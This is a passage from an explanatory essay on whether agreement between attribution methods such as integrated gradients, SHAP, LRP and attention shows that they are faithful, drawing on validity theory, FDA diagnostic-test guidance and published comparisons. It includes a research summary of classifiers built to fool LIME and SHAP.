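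By this standard, a match between two attribution methods that share most of their machinery is closer to a reliability check. When Neely and colleagues averaged the agreement between methods, they left out pairs such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a SHAP method that builds on it, because the similarity of the algorithms biases the comparison. A match between methods that work very differently would count for more, though how different two methods are depends on how they are constructed.

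Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant validity, meaning that a test should not correlate too highly with tests of other things. A similar check for attribution would test whether two methods' scores agree more closely when explaining the same output than when explaining different outputs. Two methods that both highlight the most conspicuous object in every picture, whichever output they are explaining, would agree closely but fail this check.

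Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two measures fail to converge: neither measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The function max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ illustrates the third, since leave-one-out and the Shapley value give opposite rankings even when both are calculated correctly. If both methods aim at the same quantity, though, disagreement proves that at least one is wrong, while agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both can give the same wrong answer.

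### Testing against an imperfect test

Medicine has a similar problem, though doctors can sometimes find out the truth later. A new diagnostic test often has to be judged against an older test that is known to make mistakes. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US agency that regulates such tests, works through an invented example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease.

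The new test detects 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases that it finds) is 86.3%. If researchers didn't know who was ill, they would have only the older test to compare it with. The older test is positive for 44 people, of whom 40 are ill and 4 are not. The new test is positive for 40 of these 44, or 90.9%. Treating this figure as the new test's sensitivity would overstate how well it detects real cases.

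The figure is too high because the tests tend to miss the same patients. The new test misses 7 real cases and the older one misses 11. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss about 1.5 of the same patients (7 × 11/51), but they both miss 6. With independent errors, the new test would have been positive for only about 34.5 of the older test's 44 positives, or 78%, and the comparison would have underrated it. Correlated errors can turn a bias against the new test into a bias in its favour, and we can't tell from the agreement figure alone which bias is present.

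When manufacturers compare their test with an imperfect one, the FDA advises them to report "positive percent agreement" rather than "sensitivity". The equivalent in attribution research would be to report a correlation with occlusion without calling it "faithfulness".

A third test can settle disagreements between two others, but it can't reveal the errors they share if it is used only where they disagree. In the FDA's example, the new test and the older one disagree about nine people, and an accurate tie-breaker shows that the new test was right about eight of them. Both tests are wrong about seven other people (six missed cases and one false alarm), and these errors go undetected because the tests agree. Some investigators also correct the older test's results wherever the tie-breaker contradicts them, which raises the overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA's guidance rejects this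 procedure because the agreement can only rise, and notes that even settling the disputes by coin toss would improve the figure. Using a third attribution method to settle disputes between two others would have the same problems, and the third method's accuracy would also be unknown.

### The penalty for being better

Measuring agreement with a reference penalizes a candidate for improving on it. The new test was right in eight of the same nine disagreements, but a comparison with the older test counts all nine against it. The FDA warns that a new test will agree poorly with an imperfect one if the new test is better. Agreement can also be poor because the new test is worse, and the FDA says no statistical method can determine which is the case.

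Errors in the reference limit how high an accurate method can score. If the reference's top feature is right 60% of the time, a perfect candidate will agree with it 60% of the time, while an exact copy of the reference will always agree with it. Similarly, if the reference's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, a perfect candidate scores 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 that candidate 2 got in the film-review example with a ranking unrelated to the truth. Adjusting a method to raise its score therefore pushes it towards the reference's answers, including the wrong ones.

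The ceiling matters little when the reference is much more accurate than the candidates. A candidate's agreement with the reference can differ from its true accuracy only because of inputs that the reference gets wrong. If the reference names the wrong top feature for 1% of inputs, the two figures differ by at most one percentage point, and agreement is a good measure of accuracy. If the reference is wrong for 40% of inputs, they can differ by as much as 40 points. Researchers therefore need evidence of the reference's error rate, which they can't get by comparing it with another unverified attribution method.

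## Why do attribution methods share errors?

Whether two methods make the same mistakes depends largely on their design. In some networks, methods with quite different formulas return identical scores. More often, the methods share a design choice, such as a baseline of zero, and both make errors when that choice doesn't suit the model.

### Different formulas, identical scores

Take a network that consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no bias terms (the constants that a layer usually adds to its sums), and use a baseline of zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by α. Since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), the factor passes unchanged through every layer to the output:

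f(αx) = α·f(x) for every α > 0

Now differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. The chain rule produces a factor of α on the left:

α · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(αx) = α · (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x)

Cancelling α shows that the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line, so the average equals the gradient at the input. Therefore IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is gradient × input.

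For example, f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2) outputs 4. The gradient there is (2, −1), so both methods return (6, −2). DeepLIFT and the ε version of LRP give the same scores. DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the value fed into it. Here that ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the scores are again the weights times the inputs. The ε version of LRP divides the output of 4 in proportion to the terms 6 and −2, which add up to 4, so it returns those terms.

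| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | −2 |
| DeepLIFT (rescale rule) | 6 | −2 |
| LRP (ε version) | 6 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 5 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | −2 |

Four methods agree perfectly, but removing x₁ would lower the output by 4, from 4 to 0, so it would be wrong to read the 6 as the effect of removing x₁.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the ε version of LRP equals gradient × input whenever all the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs. They also proved that this version of LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its nonlinear units output zero for an input of zero.

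Bias terms can make these methods disagree. With f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 2), the output at (3, 2) is 2. Gradient × input and LRP still give (6, −2), but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give (3, −1), because the unit is off for the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2). Most networks have bias terms, so the methods rarely match exactly in practice, but they often agree closely. When Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on image and text classifiers, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were very highly correlated except on a recurrent text network whose gates multiply signals together. Attention also multiplies quantities that the network computes from the input, so these equivalences may not carry over to language models.

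The exact version of a method matters too. VGG-16 uses only ReLUs, so the ε version of LRP would have given the same map as gradient × input. Zhang and colleagues' comparison showed an LRP map far from the gradient × input map, so the researchers presumably used one of LRP's other rules.

Sometimes methods agree because the model is simple. On a linear model the methods give the same scores, and Ancona and colleagues prove that these scores exactly predict the effect of removing any set of features. They found nearly the same thing in a very shallow network for classifying film reviews. Agreement there was a good sign, but it came from the model's simplicity, so it doesn't show that the methods are interchangeable on a deeper network.

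### Variations on one procedure

Even where their scores differ, many methods follow the same recipe. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the network f around the input x₀:

g* = the linear g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The methods differ in how they change the input and in ℓ, which measures how badly g fits. Some fit g to the network's outputs and others fit it to the network's gradients.

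| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by just under 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
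| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression. Several well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT, don't fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues then compared seven of the methods on 100 predictions from a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The explanations fell into two clusters, one from the gradient and SmoothGrad and the other from LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Han and colleagues report similar results for other models and for a dataset of home-loan applications.

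The two clusters also appear when the model is a plain linear regression, where neither is wrong. The gradient group returns the model's weights, and the larger group returns the weights multiplied by the inputs. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, and they have put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The gradient ranks x₂ first, because an extra dollar there earns far more. Gradient × input ranks x₁ first, because x₁ contributes $105,000 of the total and x₂ only $10,000. When a candidate matches the four other methods in the larger cluster, the agreement may show only that all five measure the same quantity.

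Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits the network on one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which its error is at least d. If two methods fit their linear models on the same altered inputs, their agreement is weak evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

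*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods as ways of simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. Occlusion and RISE, for instance, both replace features with zeros and differ only in how they summarise the effects, so if zero is a poor substitute for a missing feature, both methods would be affected.

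Methods in this family can still disagree. LIME, SHAP and RISE all belong to it, but they mostly highlighted different pixels in Rafferty and colleagues' mammograms. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Since methods generally disagree this much, an unusually close match between two of them is a reason to check whether they are built the same way.

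### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Many methods compute a feature's score by multiplying something by the distance between the feature and its baseline:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Kᵢ(f, x, x′)

If the feature equals its baseline value, the first factor is zero, so the score is zero whatever K is. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prove this for integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. They prove the same for the baseline Shapley value, because switching on a feature that already has its baseline value changes nothing, regardless of the order in which features are switched on. The usual example is a picture of a black dog. If black represents "absent", every black pixel scores zero, even if the network used those pixels to recognise the dog.

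Suppose a hypothetical credit model is f = ReLU(x₂ − 4x₁), where x₁ is the number of loans an applicant has defaulted on and x₂ is income in arbitrary units. An applicant with no defaults and an income of 3 gets a score of 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all give (0, 3), which credits the whole score to income. Yet a single default would have reduced the score to zero.

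Now let the baseline be an applicant with the same income and one default, (1, 3). All three methods give (3, 0), which credits everything to the clean record. The methods agree completely with either baseline, but changing the baseline reverses the explanation. Both answers are calculated correctly, since each describes the difference between the applicant and a particular comparison case. The error is to read the first explanation's zero for defaults as "the model did not take defaults into account". A second method with the same baseline would never reveal this error, but the plain gradient, (−4, 1), would.

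Using several baselines helps only partly. Hsieh and colleagues show that averaging LRP over many baselines still gives a score of zero to a feature whose value equals their mean. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that also draws its baselines at random, avoids the exact zero but still tends to give lower scores to features with typical values. Hsieh and colleagues also prove that common tests that delete or insert features have the same blind spot.

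Attribution methods can miss a feature's effect even when the feature is far from its baseline. Han and colleagues point out that methods that only switch features on and off miss how the output changes between those two settings. For example, f = sin(πx) is 0 at both the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value are 0, although the output reaches 1 halfway. Integrated gradients uses the values in between, but the rise and fall cancel, so it also gives 0.

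### Scores from unnatural inputs

Removing features often creates inputs unlike anything in the data, such as a photograph with grey squares or a medical record with an impossible combination of values. The model's outputs on these inputs determine the scores, but those outputs may have little to do with its behaviour on real inputs.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) deliberately exploited this gap in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They started with classifiers that based every decision on one sensitive attribute, such as race. They then built disguised versions that applied the biased rule to records that looked real and used a harmless feature for records that looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial records, their scores mostly reflected the harmless rule.

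The researchers tested the disguises on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and on datasets about crime in US communities and credit in Germany. The bias counts as hidden when the sensitive attribute no longer ranks first.

| Dataset | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP | SHAP disguise's match with the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
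| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule on all the test records, while those built to fool SHAP matched it on fewer. The SHAP models were also less effective when the harmless rule used two features, hiding the bias in only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of community records. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's requirement that the scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features.

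For one COMPAS record, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked equally well over a wide range of LIME's weighting settings. Replacing SHAP's usual background values with zeros made the deception stronger.

LIME and SHAP can still check each other to some extent. Slack and colleagues built a separate disguise for each method. The ones aimed at LIME did not work against SHAP, so comparing the two would have exposed them. The ones aimed at SHAP worked against LIME to varying degrees. A likely reason is that the methods alter records differently. In these experiments, LIME added random noise to the features, while SHAP replaced some of them with typical values. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is therefore some evidence against a disguise, but not proof. These classifiers were built to deceive,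 and the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary network behaves so differently on unnatural inputs. Work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that explaining a single prediction of a complex model provides no tangible information about the decision function without an added assumption, such as that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. A second method that gives the same scores for the same prediction doesn't supply that assumption.

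One remedy is to replace absent features with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over such values is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability. But they acknowledge that it can give scores to features the model never uses, as in the earlier diabetes example. It can also fail when data are sparse. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of the input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, this version of the Shapley value gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

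Methods also differ in how realistic their inputs are. With a black baseline, integrated gradients runs the network on darker versions of the whole picture, while the baseline Shapley value mixes original pixels with black ones. Sundararajan and Najmi think the mixtures are likely to be less realistic. If a network behaves oddly only on such mixtures, integrated gradients won't share the baseline Shapley value's resulting error, even with the same baseline.

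### Scores that lose track of the later layers

LRP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time, which can introduce errors. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the Shapley value is ⅓ for each feature. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x₃ and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets half instead, even though the function is the same. Any other method that splits credit equally at each multiplication would make the same error.

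A more serious problem arises when a method passes only positive scores. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in the layer below. The explanation of one output starts with the whole score on the left, and the explanation of another starts with it on the right. The splits are 60:40 and 40:60 after one layer, 52:48 and 48:52 after two, and 50.4:49.6 and 49.6:50.4 after three, so the method ends up giving almost the same explanation for both outputs. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed 150% downwards and −50% across, the gap between the two explanations would double at every layer.

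Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised a test that can detect this kind of failure. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working down, and recomputed the attribution map at each step. A map that explains the network should change when the later layers are randomized. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did while only the later layers were random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found the same insensitivity in a wider range of methods that use modified backpropagation, and traced it to the kind of convergence in the example above.

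In the Grad-CAM study, Guided Backpropagation's maps correlated to some extent with occlusion maps, even though Guided Backpropagation depends little on the later layers, which do much to distinguish one class from another. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the image itself, since both methods could favour its most detailed parts. Guided Grad-CAM, which had the highest correlation, incorporates a Guided Backpropagation map and so includes the same insensitivity to later layers in part of its calculation.

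Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence for a method, although failing it is strong evidence against one. For example, the plain gradient passes even though it gives a feature no credit wherever the output has levelled off. Both studies also used image classifiers, so they are not direct evidence about methods applied to today's language models.

### Before counting agreement as independent

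Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution method: what the output is when features are absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from baseline to input, how to alter the input, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. Not every method involves all five. The list is meant for reporting a single method, but it can also be used to compare two. Any choice that both methods make the same way could cause them to share errors.

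In theory, occlusion and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight sets of removed features, so their agreement can't show whether the values that replace those features are reasonable. Grad-CAM has much less in common with occlusion, because it works from a late layer and never masks the image. That counts in favour of the Grad-CAM study, even if occlusion is a poor standard.

Researchers can also test for some shared errors directly. If they suspect a shared baseline, they can change it in only one method. If the methods then stop agreeing, their agreement depended on the baseline, and researchers have to justify the choice of baseline on other grounds. If they suspect unnatural inputs, they can use more plausible replacements in one method and check whether the methods still agree.

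Another check is to compare the methods using a copy of the network with random later layers. If method A's scores for the trained network match method B's scores for this copy about as well as they match B's scores for the trained network, the agreement can't be due to what those layers learned. This check is a form of the discriminant validity that Campbell and Fiske asked for, and it doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. It would not catch the error in the credit example, though, because a feature at its baseline value scores zero in both networks.

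## What did comparing attention with gradients establish?

Attention weights are easy to read as explanations, and from 2019 onwards researchers tried to determine whether they are faithful by correlating them with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They first used the comparison to reject attention, and later to promote improved versions of it. A wider check then found that established attribution methods often disagreed with one another too.

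### The original comparison

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and builds a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. The model predicts from a weighted average of the hidden states, and an attention layer sets the weights. Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve tasks, including judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news stories. They reasoned that if attention weights were faithful, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

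The first test used two references, leave-one-out (measured as the shift in the output probabilities) and the size of the gradient with respect to the word's own input. Kendall's tau was calculated over all the words in each text and averaged over the test set. The ranges below cover the classes the model can predict, and the "simple encoder" is a version of the network that processes each word separately.

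| Task | Attention and gradient (BiLSTM) | Attention and leave-one-out (BiLSTM) | Attention and gradient (simple encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
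| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

If no words tie, a tau of 0.37 means the two methods put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.08 means 54%.

Jain and Wallace concluded that such consistently poor correlations "ought to give pause to practitioners". They also said that they did not consider gradients and leave-one-out to be ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. These caveats matter because, unless the reference measures are faithful, a low tau shows only that two rankings differ.

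The high figures for the simple encoder are partly built in. Jain and Wallace calculated the gradient with the attention weights held fixed. In the simple encoder, the hidden state hₜ depends only on word t, so, apart from a factor that is the same for every word,

gradient for word t = αₜ · (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

where αₜ is the word's attention weight and θ holds the weights of the output layer. The reference therefore contains the candidate's score as a factor. In a BiLSTM, word t influences every hidden state, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions s:

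gradient for word t = Σₛ αₛ · (θ · ∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

The word's own attention weight is now only one of many in the sum, so the gap between the two encoders reflects how thoroughly the BiLSTM mixes words together. Jain and Wallace suspected this, because a heat map shows each attention weight on a word even though the weight applies to a hidden state.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested attention without a reference method, by shuffling the attention weights or searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. The prediction often barely changed. For one negative film review, attention could shift from "waste" to "was" while the model's output stayed at 0.01.

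This second test drew most of the criticism. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text and in isolation from the rest of the model, which had learned to work with them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. But they called the correlation experiments "convincing" and set them aside, so they did not challenge the inference from unverified references.

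They retrained the models with equal attention on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a task of telling business stories from world news. Learned attention therefore added little in either task, yet its correlation with gradients (tau) had been 0.08–0.13 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.35–0.42 on AG News. The AG News correlations are close to those for the diabetes notes, where equal weights cut F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. The correlation evidently doesn't track how much a model's performance depends on its learned attention weights.

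The wider dispute has continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that neither side has definitive theoretical support, as both rely mainly on experiments.

### Agreement as a sign of progress

Other researchers soon made agreement with gradients a goal for attention-based methods. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace attention through all the layers of a transformer back to the input words. Both first adjust the attention weights to account for the connections that carry each position's vector straight up to the next layer. Attention rollout then multiplies the weights along each path from the output to a word and adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow between the output and the word.

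For example, suppose the output position gives weight 0.6 to position A and 0.4 to position B, and each of those gives weight 0.5 to the word "tedious". Rollout scores the word 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Flow is limited by the smaller weight on each path, so it scores the word 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

They tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Their references were gradients and "blank-out", a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word with an "unknown" marker. These are the average Spearman correlations over 2,000 sentences:

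| Scores | With blank-out | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Abnar and Zuidema concluded that rollout and flow are both better than raw attention, and that flow is more reliable than rollout. Both are much better than raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer correlates almost as well as rollout with both gradients and blank-out, and it needs no extra computation. In the last layer, flow beats rollout only when compared with gradients, although in layers two to five it is also ahead when compared with blank-out. On DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, adapted to judge film-review sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for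 flow.

As with Grad-CAM and occlusion, the blank-out result shows that rollout and flow are better than last-layer attention at predicting which single replacement would change the output most. It doesn't show that they trace how information moves through the network, which they were built to do. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had not used any benchmark that decides which inputs are relevant independently of the network. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) nevertheless adopted attention flow and, when introducing it, mentioned its closer match with gradients as a point in its favor.

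In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) noticed that an LSTM's hidden states for different words point in similar directions. If all the hidden states were identical, every set of attention weights would produce the same average, and the weights would mean nothing. They therefore added a training penalty that pushes the hidden states apart. The resulting "Diversity LSTM" was about as accurate as the ordinary one on most of the 14 tasks tested.

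Part of their evidence for faithfulness was that attention now correlated better with gradients, by 64.84% on average. This figure averages the percentage changes for each task, so the tasks with the lowest starting correlations dominate it. On one question-answering task, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70, an increase of more than 300%. The median increase is about 31%, and the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. If a closer match with gradients is evidence of faithfulness, this fall should count against the new model on that task.

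It is also unclear whether the attention weights or the gradients improved. Retraining changed both, so the gradients may have become more like the attention weights. Mohankumar and colleagues had better evidence. When they erased hidden states in order of attention weight, the Diversity LSTM's decision usually flipped sooner, and shuffling its attention weights changed its output more. Both results concern what the weights do in the model, and neither depends on the correlations.

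Mohankumar and colleagues also rejected Kendall's tau, because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise, and used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few large scores. The choice seems to matter a lot. On 20 Newsgroups, Jain and Wallace reported a tau of 0.08–0.13 between attention and gradients, while Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.72 for their ordinary LSTM. On IMDB, the tau was 0.37 and the Pearson correlation was 0.80. The networks and gradient formulas were not identical, so the measure may not explain the whole gap, but the Pearson figures alone would hardly suggest that attention and gradients disagree.

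In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested sparse attention, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero. Its supporters hoped that this would make models easier to interpret. On IMDB, the correlation between attention and importance scores fell as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues acknowledged that importance scores are not ground truth, but still surmised that "if anything" sparsity makes attention less faithful.

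Some of the fall in agreement could come from the measure, Kendall's tau-b, which cannot reach 1 when one list contains many ties and the other has none. Suppose a review has 100 words and sparse attention gives weight to only the ten most important, in exactly the right order. Of the 4,950 pairs, the 4,005 among the other 90 words are tied at zero. The remaining 945 are all in the right order, yet tau-b is only 945/√(945 × 4,950), or 0.44.

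Meister and colleagues also found that attention correlated notably better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of input words. That suggests attention weights describe something different from what the references measure. Researchers still work on sparse attention, but some now make weaker claims about it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) presents it as a way to make a network's internal connections easier to inspect and warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

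### When the references disagree

By 2021, researchers had used agreement with other methods to argue both for and against attention. Neely and colleagues asked how well those other methods agree among themselves, and compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and DeepSHAP with one another and with attention. They used two datasets of single texts, SST-2 and IMDb, and three in which the model compares two texts, SNLI, MNLI and Quora question pairs. On each dataset they trained three copies of a BiLSTM and three of DistilBERT, and explained 500 random test examples. For attention they used the raw weights in the BiLSTM and rollout in DistilBERT.

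Excluding pairs with closely related algorithms, the average tau among the five methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and only 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention's average tau with them was 0.17 across both models. Agreement was higher on single texts than on pairs of texts, particularly for the BiLSTM.

The change from one model to the other is easiest to see on a single dataset. These are the average taus on SST-2:

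| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The two models were about equally accurate here, at 83% and 84%. Anyone grading DeepLIFT by its agreement with integrated gradients would have given it a very high grade on the BiLSTM and a failing grade on DistilBERT. The 0.97 agreement between Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients is expected, because Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients, but even these two methods no longer agreed closely on DistilBERT.

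Neely and colleagues observed that if agreement is a valid test, at most one of these methods comes close to the ideal. They preferred to reject the test, arguing that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings may be equally faithful. And when two words in a pair of sentences create a contradiction, it is hard to say which is more important.

We would see low agreement if there were many good rankings, but also if there were a single correct ranking and most of the methods were bad at finding it. The measurements alone therefore don't establish that there are many good rankings. The argument for that relies on examples such as max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃, where two correct calculations give opposite orders.

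Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the argument with examples of what a low tau looks like. In one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" and the heat maps look similar, but the average tau is 0.01. In an MNLI example with an average tau of 0.05, the methods highlight visibly different words. Only the second example would trouble a user, although the tau values are almost the same.

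They recommended trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. The 2021 paper had recommended only the diagnostic tests. That was better advice, because a check against human intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What low agreement can show

If there is one correct ranking of the words, without ties, then whenever two methods order a pair of words oppositely, one of them is wrong. An average tau of 0.11 means that two methods order about 44.5% of pairs oppositely, so their error rates must add up to at least 44.5%. At least one of them must get 22% or more of the pairs wrong. The calculation doesn't show which one, and both error rates could be much higher.

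Low agreement is most informative when two methods are meant to compute the same thing. Grad-SHAP and DeepSHAP are both designed to estimate Shapley values, and their tau on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the dataset. If both used the same rule for absent words, at least one estimated those values poorly on this network. Attention flow is also a Shapley value, according to a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that Neely and colleagues cite, but it divides the flow through the attention weights rather than the model's output. Its low agreement with the SHAP methods therefore doesn't show an error in either.

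Words that hardly matter can also produce a low tau. Take a 20-word sentence in which three words matter and the other 17 have almost no effect. Suppose two methods rank those three words highest, in the same order, but rank the other 17 at random. They agree on all 54 pairs that involve an important word and on about half of the other 136, so their expected tau is 54/190, or 0.28, even though they agree about everything a user would care about. That is well above the DistilBERT average and not far below some of the figures that Jain and Wallace reported.

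Comparing only the top few words avoids this problem, but the methods still disagree. According to the 2022 follow-up by Neely and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues, who named the "disagreement problem", found widespread disagreement on tables, text and images, whether they fixed the number of top features or let it vary. Krishna and colleagues also found that the disagreement constantly frustrates people who use these methods at work. Users can't resolve it by majority vote, because related methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP would count as separate votes.

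These averages shouldn't be applied to current language models. Neely and colleagues tested DistilBERT, which has 67 million parameters, on tasks with only two or three labels. Agreement fell steeply from one small network to another, which is a reason to measure it again on any new model.

### Two references that agreed with each other

Jain and Wallace had an answer to several of these doubts. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. On average, the tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. SNLI was the one exception. They argued that if unimportant words were just adding noise, the noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, so the disagreement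 seems specific to attention.

But the two references measure nearly the same thing. In Jain and Wallace's models, a word enters the network as a 1 in its own slot of a long list of zeros. Removing the word changes that 1 to a 0, and the usual first estimate of the effect of a small change is the gradient times the size of the change:

f(word present) − f(word absent) ≈ 1 · ∂f/∂xₜ

The size of the right-hand side is their gradient score. The gradient score is therefore roughly a linear estimate of the deletion score, although deleting a word also shifts its neighbours, and only the gradient holds attention fixed. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between the two scores is closer to a test of reliability than of validity. The answer about noise is also weaker, because unimportant words may have small but real effects on the output. Two measures of sensitivity would tend to rank those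 effects alike, but there is no reason to expect attention to follow them.

The result reverses with other methods and a transformer. On DistilBERT, attention rollout had an average tau of 0.17 with the five methods that Neely and colleagues tested, while those methods averaged only 0.11 with one another. Nobody has proposed that attention is the most trustworthy of the group, but the odd-one-out argument would imply it.

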